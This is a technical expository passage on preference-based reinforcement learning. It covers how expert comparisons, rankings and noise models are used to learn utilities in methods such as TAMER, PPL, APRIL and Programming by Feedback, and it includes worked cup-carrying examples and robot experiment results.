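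The three games understate the human effort, because each trainer had completed two practice runs. The result still shows that ordinary people can give this kind of feedback, since at least a quarter of the trainers could not program. In Mountain Car, the four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the fifteen with one. However, programs trained by the worst five trainers did somewhat worse than a well-tuned conventional learner.

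TAMER requires a trainer who can tell almost immediately whether an action will turn out well. Knox and Stone also suspect that trainers raise their standards as the program improves. A trainer might then approve of a move in the first game and disapprove of the same move in the fourth.

### Ratings

An expert who rates a finished trajectory has more time to think and can see how it ended. Daniel and colleagues used numerical ratings of whole trajectories in 2014. A program can turn ratings into comparisons, but it cannot recover the ratings from the comparisons. If the expert rates 20 trajectories, for example, the program can order all 190 pairs except ties.

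Wirth and colleagues doubt whether people can convey this extra information reliably. If standards rise during a session, a carry that scored 7 early on might score 5 an hour later, and the program would record a difference that isn't there. In a comparison, the expert judges both carries by the same standard. The survey does mention experiments by Kupcsik and colleagues in which mixing ratings and comparisons worked better, but Wirth and colleagues call for more tests with people.

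### Comparing actions, states and trajectories

An expert asked to compare two actions in the same state, such as slowing down and speeding up, may judge which is better for the next second or which is better for the whole task. If she judges by the whole task, the program only has to take the preferred action in every state, but she has to foresee everything that follows. A method by Fürnkranz and colleagues, described in a later section, shows her what happens after each action so that she doesn't have to predict it. If she judges only by the next second, her answers are easier to give but hard to use, because the program cannot weigh a small gain in one state against a loss in another.

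Comparisons of states have the same ambiguity. In 2010, Zucker and colleagues used them for a robot walking over rough terrain, where an expert can see that one foothold is safer than another without knowing how to move the legs. The program fitted a utility function to the expert's answers and gave it to a planner, which searched for a good route. The expert could then add comparisons involving any state the planner had reached. But these answers don't determine whether one bad foothold is worse than four mediocre ones. Wirth and colleagues explain that Zucker's group therefore treated the learned utility as an approximate reward, which the planner could add up. The planner also needed an accurate model of how the robot moves.

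Chess commentators mark positions as a slight, moderate or decisive advantage for one side, which provides state comparisons that take the long term into account. Wirth and Fürnkranz used such annotations to learn a utility function that came close to a very good hand-written one. Their best results required 2.12 million comparisons, even though the function had only 15 features.

Mayeur and colleagues obtained state comparisons without asking anyone. When an incompetent rider steers a bicycle, its state usually gets worse, so each state is probably better than the next. In a simulation with a known transition model, 20 sequences of five states from a random rider were enough to learn a utility that kept the bicycle upright for 30,000 steps in all 100 runs. This method depends on states reliably getting worse. In Mountain Car with very little friction, a car that rolls away from the goal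 can just as easily roll back, and the method did worse than a standard algorithm.

Wirth and colleagues consider comparisons of whole trajectories the least demanding for the expert, who sees the outcome and doesn't have to predict it. Such comparisons are also the most general, since comparing two actions in the same state amounts to comparing two one-step trajectories. Snippets of trajectories take less time to watch, but the expert may have to predict what happens next.

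### Which step mattered

Experts can easily compare whole trajectories, but it is hard for the learner to work out which steps made one better than the other. Suppose a robot arm spills what it is carrying 14 seconds into trajectory A, and the expert prefers trajectory B. The arm may have spilled because it turned sharply a second earlier, or because it had picked up too much speed before that. The other steps of A may have been better than anything in B.

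One way to deal with this is not to divide up the credit at all. The program learns a utility for the trajectory as a whole,

U(τ) = θ·ψ(τ),

where ψ(τ) can contain any features of the trajectory, including ones that belong to no particular step, such as how smooth the movement was overall. The program then looks for a better policy by changing its parameters, running it and scoring the result. This is policy search, which is simple but wasteful, because the program learns nothing about which part of a run to change. Wirth and colleagues put its usual limit at around a hundred parameters.

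The alternative is to assume that the utility is a sum over the steps:

U(τ) = Σₜ U(sₜ, aₜ).

A preference for B over A now means that the utilities of B's steps add up to more than those of A's. One such inequality only weakly constrains the utility of any single step, but steps of the same kind appear in many trajectories in different combinations. The program can look for step utilities that satisfy all the inequalities together, much as one could estimate grocery prices from knowing which basket in each of many pairs cost more. Step utilities can serve as rewards for standard reinforcement learning. They are also easier to transfer to a new environment, because they don't depend on how the old one responded to actions.

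Adding up a score for each step relies on a strong assumption, that the expert judges each step by its state and action alone and that her overall judgement is the total. An expert might accept one spill to save 30 seconds but not two to save a minute, because two spills ruin the carpet. If each spill carries a penalty of c and every ten seconds a penalty of 1, her answers require c < 3 and 2c > 6, which no value of c satisfies. The program could solve this by including the number of earlier spills in the state, but someone has to realise that the state needs this information.

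### Why both trajectories start in the same place

An expert who compares carries from different starting states may be judging the results, or how well the robot coped with an easier or harder start. If she judges results, the learner can compare the two sums as usual. If she judges how well the robot coped, the learner has to subtract from each sum the result the robot could have expected from that start. Wirth and colleagues suggest a correction of this kind, but the expected result depends on the utility that the learner is still estimating. This helps to explain why they knew of no algorithm that could use such comparisons when they wrote their 2017 survey. Many methods also compare each new trajectory with the best one so far, which is fair only if both started in the same state.

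In their 2013 survey, Wirth and Fürnkranz suggest adding a virtual first state that leads at random to the real one. This formally meets the requirement that all trajectories start in the same state, but the expert may still have to compare a trajectory that really starts in an easy state with one that starts in a hard state.

The 2017 survey's claim seems too broad even for the methods it covers. One of them, by Christiano and colleagues, compares short clips that generally begin in different states. It assumes that every answer reflects the sum of rewards within each clip. Researchers later studied whether people answer that way.

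### What people judge in a snippet

Suppose two five-second snippets both start with the robot 10 seconds from the table. The robot moves towards the table in one and away from it in the other. Nothing spills, so with a penalty of 0.1 per second both have a summed reward of −0.5, and a learner that assumes people compare these sums would predict that they are equally likely to choose either snippet. Most people would surely prefer the one in which the robot moves towards the table.

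In 2022, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* that people judge a snippet by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. If actions have certain outcomes,

regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)],

where V* is the best return available from a state. Moving towards the table has a regret of −1 − (−0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Moving away leaves the robot 15 seconds from the table and has a regret of −1 − (−0.5 − 1.5) = 1. The formula also subtracts the value of the starting state, so it can handle snippets that start in different places. For two complete trajectories from the same start, it gives the same order as the sum, so the early methods that compared only such pairs avoided the problem.

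Knox and colleagues collected answers from people who had learned the rules of a simple delivery task on a grid. Regret predicted their choices better than summed reward did, and the rewards learned under the regret model led to better policies. They also proved that, with unlimited answers that follow the regret model, a learner can recover a reward equivalent to the true one, whereas the summed-reward model fails to do this in several settings. The regret model requires more computation, because V* changes with every candidate reward.

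Methods based on sums can still be useful. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox et al., 2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by sums. The learner ends up with a score for how good each action is compared with the best one available. Knox and colleagues found that using this score as a reward does little harm if the designer avoids one particular pitfall.

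The way people judge can also be changed. In 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that they could bring people's answers closer to a chosen model by training the people, showing them the quantities the model uses, or rewording the question.

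## Learning a utility from ranked trajectories: PPL and APRIL

A robot swarm is a large group of small, cheap robots that work together. Someone who wants a swarm to explore a building can see whether it is exploring well, but she would find it much harder to say what each robot should do at each moment, because the goal concerns the whole group. She can't demonstrate the behaviour either, since she would have to steer all the robots at once. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, compare the problem to designing an ant so that its colony does a given job. Their method, PPL, requires only that the expert can rank what the robots do.

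Simulators are also unattractive for swarms. The computation needed for a simulation grows faster than the number of robots, and small manufacturing differences between the robots make its results inaccurate. Akrour and colleagues therefore designed PPL to work without a simulator. This means PPL can't solve a decision process with known transition probabilities, as Abbeel and Ng's method does in every round, or use features that the robot can't measure itself, such as its distance from a target.

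PPL follows the usual loop of showing the expert a behaviour, recording the expert's judgement and updating the learner. The expert ranks each new policy against all the earlier ones, and the program fits a utility function to the ranking. The robot then tries many new policies on its own, scores them with the utility function, and picks one to show the expert next.

### Two descriptions of a policy

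In PPL, a policy is a small neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and its parameters are the network's weights. A few dozen answers are far too few to learn a utility for each list of weights, because that function would be too irregular. A tiny change in one weight can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and change the rest of the run, so two policies with nearly identical weights may deserve very different scores.

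Akrour and colleagues therefore describe each policy in two ways. The first description is the policy's parameters, which the program uses to run the policy and create variations of it. The program learns the utility from the second description, which records what the robot did.

The second description is built from the robot's sensor readings and motor commands, which the robot records at every step as a list of numbers. The program keeps a list as the centre of a new cluster if it differs from every centre kept so far by more than a threshold ε in at least one number. A trajectory's description μ is the fraction of time the robot spent in each cluster.

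Suppose a robot arm records only its speed and the tilt of the cup, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.45. The first reading, (0.2, 0.1), starts cluster 1. The next, (0.4, 0.2), differs from it by at most 0.2 in either value, so it joins the same cluster. A later reading of (0.9, 0.1) differs by 0.7 in speed and starts cluster 2. If the arm spends 15 of 20 steps in the first cluster and 5 in the second, μ = (0.75, 0.25). If a later run adds a third cluster, the program appends a zero to the old description, making it (0.75, 0.25, 0).

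No one has to define features in advance, an advantage over most of the methods described so far. However, the fractions discard the order of events. In one of the PPL tests, a robot moved on a grid of 16 cells with four possible moves in each, which allows 4¹⁶ policies, or more than four billion. The fractions could distinguish only 6,334 of them. The clusters also leave out anything the sensors miss, such as a spill that the arm can't detect. A smaller ε makes the description more detailed, but the number of clusters grows exponentially with the precision.

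### The ranking support vector machine

The utility of a trajectory is a weighted sum of these fractions, U(τ) = w·μ(τ). To find the weights, PPL uses a ranking support vector machine, a standard method for learning a score from ordered pairs. For each pair i in which the expert ranked one trajectory above another, it solves

minimise ½‖w‖² + K Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to w·μ(betterᵢ) − w·μ(worseᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

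The constraints require the better trajectory to win by a margin of at least 1. If an answer can't be satisfied together with the others, ξᵢ measures how far its margin falls short, and K sets the penalty on each shortfall. The first term selects the smallest weights that meet the constraints. Without the required margin, the weights could shrink towards zero and still order every pair correctly.

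In the cup example, let the features be time in tens of seconds and the number of spills, and let K be large enough that no answer falls short of the required margin of 1. The expert preferred carry B = (3, 0) to carry A = (2, 1). The difference B − A is (1, −1), so the weights must satisfy w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1, and the smallest such weights are (0.5, −0.5). The spill weight is negative, as it should be, but the time weight is positive. The 50-second carry C = (5, 0) therefore has a utility of 2.5, higher than B's 1.5. The learned utility rewards slowness because the better carry in the comparison also happened to be the slower one.

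Now suppose the expert sees C and prefers B. This adds the constraint −2w₁ ≥ 1, and the solution changes to (−0.5, −1.5). Both weights now have the right sign, but A and C tie at −2.5, so the program can't predict which she would choose. If she chooses A, the solution becomes (−1, −2), exactly the weights we assumed for her. This match is partly luck, because an expert for whom a spill was as bad as a delay of 15 or 25 seconds, instead of 20, would have given the same three answers and received the same weights.

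In PPL, each weight belongs to a cluster, so it is a rough value for one kind of moment in the robot's run. Akrour and colleagues point out that this value is relative to the policies the expert has seen. Early on, leaving the counter may separate good runs from bad ones and so get a high weight. Once every run leaves the counter, that weight can fall.

### Searching for the next policy

The program now uses the utility to search for a policy. PPL does this with an evolution strategy. In each round, it makes seven random variations of the best parameters so far, runs each one and keeps those that improve the score. After several rounds, the robot shows the best policy to the expert.

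The learned utility is a poor guide to behaviour that nobody has seen yet. A cluster that appears in none of the ranked trajectories has a weight of 0, so the program gains nothing by discovering it. To encourage exploration, PPL adds a diversity bonus and maximises

F = U + αE,

where E compares the candidate with the most similar policy the expert has already ranked. For two policies, let p be the number of clusters that only the first visits, q the number that only the second visits, and r the number they share. Their difference is

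Δ = (p + q − r) / √((p + r)(q + r)),

and E is the smallest Δ between the candidate and any earlier policy. Two policies that visit the same clusters have a Δ of −1. If they visit five clusters each and share none, Δ is 2. The program raises α after the robot has shown an improved policy and lowers it after a failure.

Akrour and colleagues prove that PPL converges on an artificial task in which an agent must walk along a row of N states to the last one. A newly drawn candidate gets exactly one state further than the best policy so far with probability at least 1/(eN). If α is small enough, the program then selects this candidate over any that don't get as far. The proof relies on a simple relation between parameters and behaviour, which doesn't hold for a neural network in a maze.

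### One robot in a maze, then two in an arena

Akrour and colleagues tested PPL on a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors, each with a range of 6 centimetres, and two motors. Its neural network had 121 parameters. A simulated expert preferred the policy that got closer to a green zone at the far end of a maze, or reached it sooner. The robot had 2,000 steps, about twice as many as it needed. The task was difficult because the short-range sensors gave the same readings everywhere far from a wall.

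Over 41 runs, PPL reached the green zone after showing the expert an average of 39 policies. A search that learned no utility and showed her every candidate needed 140. When Akrour and colleagues learned the utility from the network's parameters instead of the clusters, the advantage disappeared. This is good evidence for the second description, since the two versions differed in nothing else.

In the second test, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena together. The simulated expert counted the floor tiles that either robot explored while the two were close together. Good runs were rare because most policies let the robots wander apart. PPL made progress after showing the expert about a tenth as many policies as the search without a learned utility.

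PPL was also compared with novelty search, which ignores quality and always picks the policy least like the earlier ones. On the grid of 16 cells, novelty search found an optimal policy after about 20 steps and PPL after about 30. In the maze and the arena, novelty search did worse than even the search without a learned utility. Exploration alone seems to be enough only when there are few behaviours to explore.

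The figure of 39 understates both the feedback the expert gives and the number of runs the robot makes. The expert ranks each policy against all earlier ones. Finding the right place in a list of nearly 39 takes five or six pairwise comparisons, so she gives much more than 39 bits of information. The robot also ran seven variations in each of ten rounds before it showed her the next policy. By the time it reached the green zone, it had made more than 2,500 runs that she never saw. These runs are quick in the simulator that Akrour and colleagues used to make their tests reproducible, but they would take a long time on the physical robots for which the method was designed.

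### Which trajectory is worth showing

The diversity bonus rewards all new behaviour equally, even behaviour the expert will almost certainly dislike. A better rule would account for what her answer could lead to. People who built tools for choosing images and products had already worked on such rules.

*Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) describes a tool for artists who know how a surface should look but not which settings produce it. The artist sees two images and picks the better one. The program estimates a utility for every possible setting, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. It then chooses the next image by expected improvement, which is the average amount by which an image would beat the current best, counting zero where it would be worse. The program therefore doesn't ask about settings that are uncertain but probably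 bad.

Five people used the tool to find a target image among 38 materials. They needed 8.56 clicks on average with expected improvement and 17.87 when the program chose the image it was most uncertain about. In simulated tests with six settings, however, neither rule found the best combination within 50 questions. Brochu and colleagues also estimated the utility directly from the settings. In a robot, this would mean learning the utility from the parameters, an approach that had failed in the maze.

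Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, studied programs that show a customer several products and learn from her choice. They score a set of products by its expected utility of selection, the average utility of whichever product she picks. For two options x and y, this is

EUS(x, y) = P(x ≻ y) E[U(x) | x ≻ y] + P(y ≻ x) E[U(y) | y ≻ x].

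If she answers without mistakes, she always picks the better one, so the expression equals E[max(U(x), U(y))], the expected value of the larger utility.

In the cup example, suppose the best carry so far is C, and the weights (−1, −2) and (−1, −50) are equally likely. The program could show the expert a slightly faster clean carry, D, which takes 48 seconds. D's utility is −4.8 under both sets of weights, and C's is −5, so EUS(D, C) = −4.8. The program could instead show her A, whose utility is −4 under the first set and −52 under the second, an average of −28. But if the second set is right, she will reject A and keep C, so EUS(A, C) = ½(−4) + ½(−5) = −4.5. The program should therefore show A. Her answer will also reveal which weights are right, which her answer about D would not, because both sets of weights predict that she will prefer D.

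Viappiani and Boutilier prove that asking questions that teach the program a lot does not conflict with offering options that are good for the customer, provided the program looks only one answer ahead and the customer makes no mistakes. The short proof outlined in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) starts with any question and replaces each option with the product the program would recommend if the customer chose that option. If she answered the new question by picking the replacement for her old choice, she would get what the program would have recommended after the old question. Picking her real favourite among the replacements is at least as good. So for every question there is a set of products at least as valuable to choose from as the question is to learn from. The set with the highest expected utility of selection is therefore also the best question.

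This result saves a lot of computation. With 506 products, an exact search for the best question took two weeks, while building a set one product at a time took less than a second. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) shows that this shortcut works because a product adds less to a large set than to a small one, which limits how much worse the resulting set can be than the best one.

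### APRIL's selection rule

*APRIL* (Active Preference-based Reinforcement Learning; Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) applied expected utility of selection to robots. It keeps PPL's clusters and support vector machine but replaces the diversity bonus with this criterion. The expert also has less to do, because she compares each new trajectory only with the best one so far.

Let W be the set of all weights that agree with her answers. A candidate trajectory x splits W into two parts. Under the weights in W⁺, x is better than the current best trajectory b, and under those in W⁻, b is better. The expected utility of selection is then

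EUS(x) = P(W⁺) E[w·μ(x) | W⁺] + P(W⁻) E[w·μ(b) | W⁻].

Because utility is a weighted sum, averaging w·μ(x) over all the weights in W⁺ gives the same result as averaging the weights first. APRIL therefore needs only the average weights and probability of each part. With hundreds of clusters, it can't compute these exactly, so it approximates both.

To approximate the average weights in W⁺, the program adds a hypothetical answer, that the expert prefers x to b, to her real ones and solves the support vector problem again. The resulting weights, w⁺, lie at the centre of the largest ball that fits inside W⁺. This centre is usually close to the average unless the number of dimensions is large. Adding the opposite answer instead gives w⁻ in the same way.

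For the probabilities, APRIL uses the minimum value F that the support vector problem reaches. If W⁺ is narrow, the program needs large weights to achieve the required margin, so F(w⁺) is large. The reciprocal 1/F(w⁺) can therefore stand in for the probability of W⁺. The score of a policy π is an average over the trajectories it produces:

AEUS(π) = E[ w⁺·μ(x)/F(w⁺) + w⁻·μ(b)/F(w⁻) ].

The reciprocals don't add up to 1, as probabilities would, but their ratio can be quite accurate. In the cup example, after the expert has preferred B to both A and C, take C as the carry to beat and A as the candidate. A is better if a spill is as bad as a delay of between 10 and 30 seconds, and C is better if it is worse than that. If all directions of w are equally likely, A is better in 59% of the remaining ones. The two support vector problems give the weights (−1, −2) and (−0.5, −2.5), with minimum values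 of 2.5 and 3.25. The reciprocals of these values give A a share of 57%. This example has only two dimensions. In synthetic tests with 10 to 100 dimensions, the approximation worsened as the number of dimensions grew, but the rule remained useful.

The rule also encourages exploration without a separate bonus. When the program treats a candidate trajectory with a new cluster as one the expert liked, the support vector machine can give that cluster a positive weight, which raises the candidate's score. In PPL, a new cluster has a weight of 0 until the expert ranks a trajectory that contains it.

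Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that APRIL loses Viappiani and Boutilier's guarantee. It also has no formula for the chance of a wrong answer. Akrour and colleagues assume that some weights will always fit the answers, because there are far fewer answers than clusters.

### Mountain Car and cancer treatment

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two standard problems. In Mountain Car, the state is the car's position and speed. In the cancer problem, adapted from Zhao and colleagues' simulated trial, it is tumour size and toxicity, and the policy sets a dose between 0 and 1 each month for a year. The neural networks had 37 parameters for the car and 397 for the treatment, which makes the problems look larger than they are, since each network only mapped two inputs to one output.

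A program played the expert in both tests. For the car, it preferred the trajectory that reached the top soonest or, failing that, came closest to it. For the treatment, it preferred the trajectory with the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end of the year. This rule weights the two equally, so the test does not address how a doctor would weigh them.

Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with Abbeel and Ng's method and with CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy that searches the parameters directly, without learning a utility. They averaged the results over 101 runs.

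| Method | Help from the expert | Cancer treatment | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | One expert trajectory at the start | Optimal policy in the 2nd round | Optimal policy after 7 rounds on average |
| APRIL | One comparison per round | Catches up after 15 comparisons | Catches up after 15 comparisons |
| CMA-ES | Judgements of the policies it tries | Stays far from the target | Never catches up |

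Fifteen yes-or-no answers are very few for a search over 397 parameters. Learning a utility helps, because CMA-ES failed when the expert saw the same number of trajectories. In the cancer problem, CMA-ES did even worse when Akrour and colleagues added random noise to the patient's response. But this comparison counts only the trajectories that the expert saw, and APRIL also made many more runs. In the cancer problem, it ran each candidate policy 11 times to estimate its score.

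The comparison with inverse reinforcement learning is harder to interpret because the two methods received different help. Inverse reinforcement learning started with a good demonstration and needed nothing more from the expert, so its two or seven rounds count only computation, whereas APRIL's 15 count answers from a person. The numbers therefore don't show which method learns faster, but they do show that about 15 comparisons could replace a good demonstration on these two problems. That is more useful to know for a swarm, because nobody can steer one to give a demonstration.

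Inverse reinforcement learning also had to work without its usual hand-made features. Akrour and colleagues attribute its slower progress in Mountain Car to this. Runs ended as soon as the car reached the top, so the top never appeared as a cluster that the method could reward highly. The clusters also limit APRIL, because its fractions always add up to 1 and two runs with the same proportions have the same description even if one took twice as long. The simulated expert cared about arrival time, which APRIL could learn only indirectly, from the kinds of movement in fast runs. It still succeeded, presumably because fast and slow runs in Mountain Car differ in other ways.

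Both tests left out mistakes by the expert. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag used a successor to APRIL that allowed for errors, and had a person teach a small real robot to drive up to another one. After five answers, the policies in all five runs reached the goal. Average performance fell at the next step because in one run the person had preferred a trajectory that spent much less time at the goal. Akrour and colleagues concluded that a method for real robots has to take such mistakes into account.

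## When the expert answers wrongly: noise models and Programming by Feedback

In the cup example, the expert preferred carry B to A, B to C, and A to C. If t is the penalty for ten seconds and c the penalty for a spill, these answers imply that c is between t and 3t. Suppose the program now shows her A next to a new carry, E, which takes 10 seconds and spills twice. Under her weights of (−1, −2), A has a utility of −4 and E of −5, so she should choose A. But she glances away, misses one of the two spills, and chooses E.

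Her choice implies that −t − 2c > −2t − c, or c < t, but her earlier preference for B over A requires c > t. No pair of weights satisfies both conditions, so a program that takes every answer as true must reject every pair, including the expert's own. If she had seen A and B a second time and picked A, no utility of any form could fit her answers.

The support vector machine in PPL and APRIL still returns weights, because it allows answers to fall short of the required margin. But with a large penalty K on each shortfall, the weights change from (−1, −2) to (−0.5, 0). The two conflicting answers cancel out, nothing else in the data shows that spills are bad, and the learned utility now ranks E first. One more correct answer about A and B would restore the old weights. Until then, the program has no measure of how far to trust its current weights. APRIL estimates probabilities from the minimum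 value of the support vector problem, and that value now includes a penalty of 2K for the conflict, whichever hypothetical answer the program adds. If K is large, this penalty is much larger than most of the differences APRIL relies on.

### Formulas for a wrong answer

A noise model gives the probability that the expert chooses the better trajectory as a function of the margin z between the two trajectories' utilities. A wrong answer then makes the utility functions it contradicts less probable without ruling them out.

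The oldest of the common models goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that people perceive each option's value with a random, normally distributed error. The probability of a correct answer is

P = Φ(z/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of the error in the perceived difference. For a margin of 1 and a spread of 1, P is 0.84. Brochu and colleagues used this model for images, and Wilson and colleagues apply it to policies in the method described in the next section.

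The logistic model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

which gives 0.73 for a margin of 1. It is the softmax rule from inverse reinforcement learning with only two options. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which applies the model to clinicians' annotations, notes that Elo ratings, familiar from chess, approximate it too.

In 2013, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, proposed a ridge model, in which the expert makes mistakes only if the margin is smaller than a threshold δ. Below the threshold, the probability of a correct answer rises in a straight line:

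P = 1/2 + z/(2δ) for z between 0 and δ, and P = 1 above δ.

With a threshold of 2, a margin of 1 gives 0.75.

The scales are conventions, so these three probabilities don't show that one model assumes a more reliable expert than another. Multiplying the margin by 1.67 in the logistic formula would raise its probability from 0.73 to 0.84, the same as the normal model's. The important difference is how the models treat blatant mistakes. With the scales matched, a wrong answer at a margin of 4 has a probability of about 1 in 800 under the logistic model and 1 in 30,000 under the normal model, and is impossible under the ridge model with a threshold of 2.

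The support vector machine's hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), is a penalty and doesn't give a probability. Taking e to the power of minus the loss doesn't give one either, because the values for the two possible answers don't add up to 1. They are 0.37 and 0.37 at a margin of 0, and 1 and 0.14 at a margin of 1.

With the penalty for ten seconds fixed at 1, the logistic noise model gives the expert's four answers, including the mistake, a probability of 0.13 if the penalty for a spill is 2, its true value, and 0.19 if it is 1. If it is 50, the probability is practically zero, because choosing A over C would then have been a mistake at a margin of 47. The expert's mistake therefore makes the program slightly favour too small a penalty, but the true value remains plausible. If she compares A and B correctly two more times, the true value becomes the better fit, giving her six answers a probability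 of 0.068, compared with 0.048 for a penalty of 1.

### A threshold nobody knows

Each model has a parameter that someone must set (the spread, the scale or the threshold), and ten answers are hardly enough to estimate it. Akrour and colleagues chose the ridge model because they could average over the threshold δ with a short calculation, assuming that every value between 0 and M is equally likely.

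For a positive margin z no larger than M, the thresholds fall into two groups. If δ is less than z, the answer is certainly right. If δ is larger, it is right with probability 1/2 + z/(2δ). The average is therefore

P = (1/M) [ ∫₀ᶻ 1 dδ + ∫ᶻᴹ (1/2 + z/(2δ)) dδ ]

= (1/M) [ z + (M − z)/2 + (z/2) ln(M/z) ]

= 1/2 + (z/2M)(1 + ln(M/z)).

For negative margins, the same formula with |z| in place of z inside the logarithm gives the probability that the expert chooses the worse trajectory. For z = 1 and M = 2, half of the possible thresholds lie below the margin, and the expert always answers correctly at those thresholds. At the others, the probability of a correct answer averages 0.85, so the overall probability is 0.92.

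| Margin | Normal, spread 1 | Logistic | Ridge, threshold 2 | Ridge, threshold unknown, M = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.99997 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |

Akrour and colleagues modeled the expert as having a new threshold for each answer instead of one fixed threshold, so the program applies the averaged formula to each answer separately. With a fixed threshold, a single large mistake could stop the program from ever identifying an otherwise consistent utility. A new threshold each time makes learning slower but allows for an expert who gets tired or changes her mind, or for several people taking turns.

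M, which is fixed in advance, is easier to interpret than a spread because it is in the same units as utility. If the weight vector has length 1 and a trajectory's features are the fractions of time it spends in each state, two trajectories can differ in utility by at most √2. Setting M to half of that assumes that the expert never gets a pair wrong when the two utilities differ by more than half the maximum. If she does, the formula assigns her true utility a probability of zero, and the program has the same problem it had with E and A.

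### How Programming by Feedback works

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, put this noise model into a complete method. They presented it as a new way of programming, in which the computer writes the program and the user only judges what it does. Like APRIL, the method scores a trajectory by a weighted sum of features, w·μ(τ), but it keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best guess. It starts by treating all weights of length 1 as equally likely and shows the user a first trajectory. Then it repeats the following steps:

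1. Find the policy whose comparison with the best trajectory so far has the highest expected utility of selection.
2. Run that policy and show the user the result.
3. Ask whether it is better or worse than the best trajectory so far, as she remembers it.
4. Update the distribution over the weights.

When the user stops, the program returns the policy with the highest expected utility. Showing one trajectory at a time halves what she has to watch, but she has to compare it with an earlier one from memory.

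The update in step 4 multiplies the probability of each w by the averaged ridge formula for the new answer, so after n answers

P(w | answers) ∝ ∏ᵢ [1/2 + (zᵢ/2M)(1 + ln(M/|zᵢ|))],

where zᵢ is the margin, under w, of the trajectory she preferred in answer i. Margins beyond M or −M count as M or −M. The program can't sum over all possible weights, so it works with a large random sample of them. On a small real robot in 2013, it drew 50,000 sets of weights and adjusted their probabilities after every answer.

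Step 1 is harder, because standard reinforcement learning maximises a weighted sum of features, and the expected utility of selection is not one. The program instead solves a series of ordinary problems. It draws one set of weights from the distribution and finds the best policy for them. It then averages all the weights under which this policy beats the current best trajectory, finds the best policy for that average, and repeats. Akrour and colleagues prove that the score never falls from one round to the next, and in their experiments it stopped rising within ten rounds. Because the program may stop at a local maximum, it starts again from ten different draws and keeps the best result.

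### Choosing questions as if the answers were right

Viappiani and Boutilier's shortcut for finding the best question assumes that the user makes no mistakes. Without this shortcut, the program would have to solve two more decision problems for every pair it considers. Akrour and colleagues therefore choose each question as if the answer will be right, use the noise model only when they update the weights, and prove that the resulting loss is small.

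If the user picks the worse of two trajectories, she loses the margin z. This happens with probability 1 − P(z), so her expected loss is z(1 − P(z)). The expected loss is zero for identical trajectories, where a mistake doesn't matter, and for margins of M or more, where she makes no mistakes. It peaks at M/19.64 when the margin is about 0.28M, where she errs about 18% of the time. The program can't lose more than this by ignoring mistakes when it chooses a pair. In the cup example with M = 2, this bound is a utility of 0.1, the penalty for one second of delay.

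The bound is reassuring early in learning, when a good question can gain far more than M/20, but it guarantees nothing late in learning, when the remaining candidates are all within M/20 of one another. It also assumes that the algorithm can choose both trajectories freely. Akrour and colleagues use a property of the selection rule to argue that keeping the best trajectory so far as one of the two should work well in practice, but they left the exact loss to later work.

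### Why the first and last questions go wrong

Near the end of learning, every trajectory the program shows is good and the margins between them are small, so all the noise models predict many mistakes. Early comparisons are difficult for a similar reason. If the cup falls at the counter in one trajectory and a metre further on in another, the user may not prefer either. Akrour and colleagues add that she gets little in return for her effort at either stage, which may make her careless and her next answers worse.

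One remedy is to let the expert say that she can't choose. In their other 2013 paper, Akrour and colleagues allowed the answer "neither better nor worse", having found while working with robots that two trajectories are often equally inappropriate. The program records this answer as two opposite preferences, which raises the probability of weights that give both trajectories the same utility. They warn, however, that if a user sees no difference between bad and very bad, the program has little to guide its search, because everything except the exact target gets the same answer.

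### Experiments on robots and in simulation

In 2013, an e-puck, a small robot with a camera of 52 by 39 pixels, learned to drive up to another robot. Akrour and colleagues reduced the image to 16 states: five distances times three directions, plus one for nothing in sight. With five possible movements in each state, there were about 150 billion policies. After each run of 80 steps, the person touched the robot's front sensors for "better" or its back sensors for "worse".

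The robot needed about five answers, which the researchers provided. In one run, a wrong third answer gave "nothing in sight" the highest weight of all 16 states, and the robot began to avoid the other robot. The weights recovered after the next answer. This is the most direct evidence that the noise model helps the robot recover from wrong answers, but it comes from one mistake in one easy task, with no control run without the model.

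The 2014 experiments included a real Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, which had to reach a given posture, such as a raised hand. It had three possible actions and ten steps. With 13 states, it needed 10 answers on average over five runs, and with 20 states it needed 24. The larger version probably needed more answers partly because it left no room for wasted steps. Its shortest successful sequence took all ten steps, compared with five in the smaller version. Akrour and colleagues don't specify who answered the questions.

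In the remaining tests, a program simulated the user and drew its mistakes from the ridge model. The table includes an earlier test from 2013 in which the simulated expert preferred whichever trajectory reached the target first.

| Task | What the learner had | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of 25 cells, 2013 | Moves that fail half the time | 60, after which 75% of 41 runs reached the target |
| The same grid, 2014 | A transition model estimated from 1,000 random moves | About 30 |
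| Balancing a pole on a cart | Nine features and 33,000 recorded transitions | 2 |
| Riding a bicycle | A simulator and a neural network with 210 parameters | 15 |

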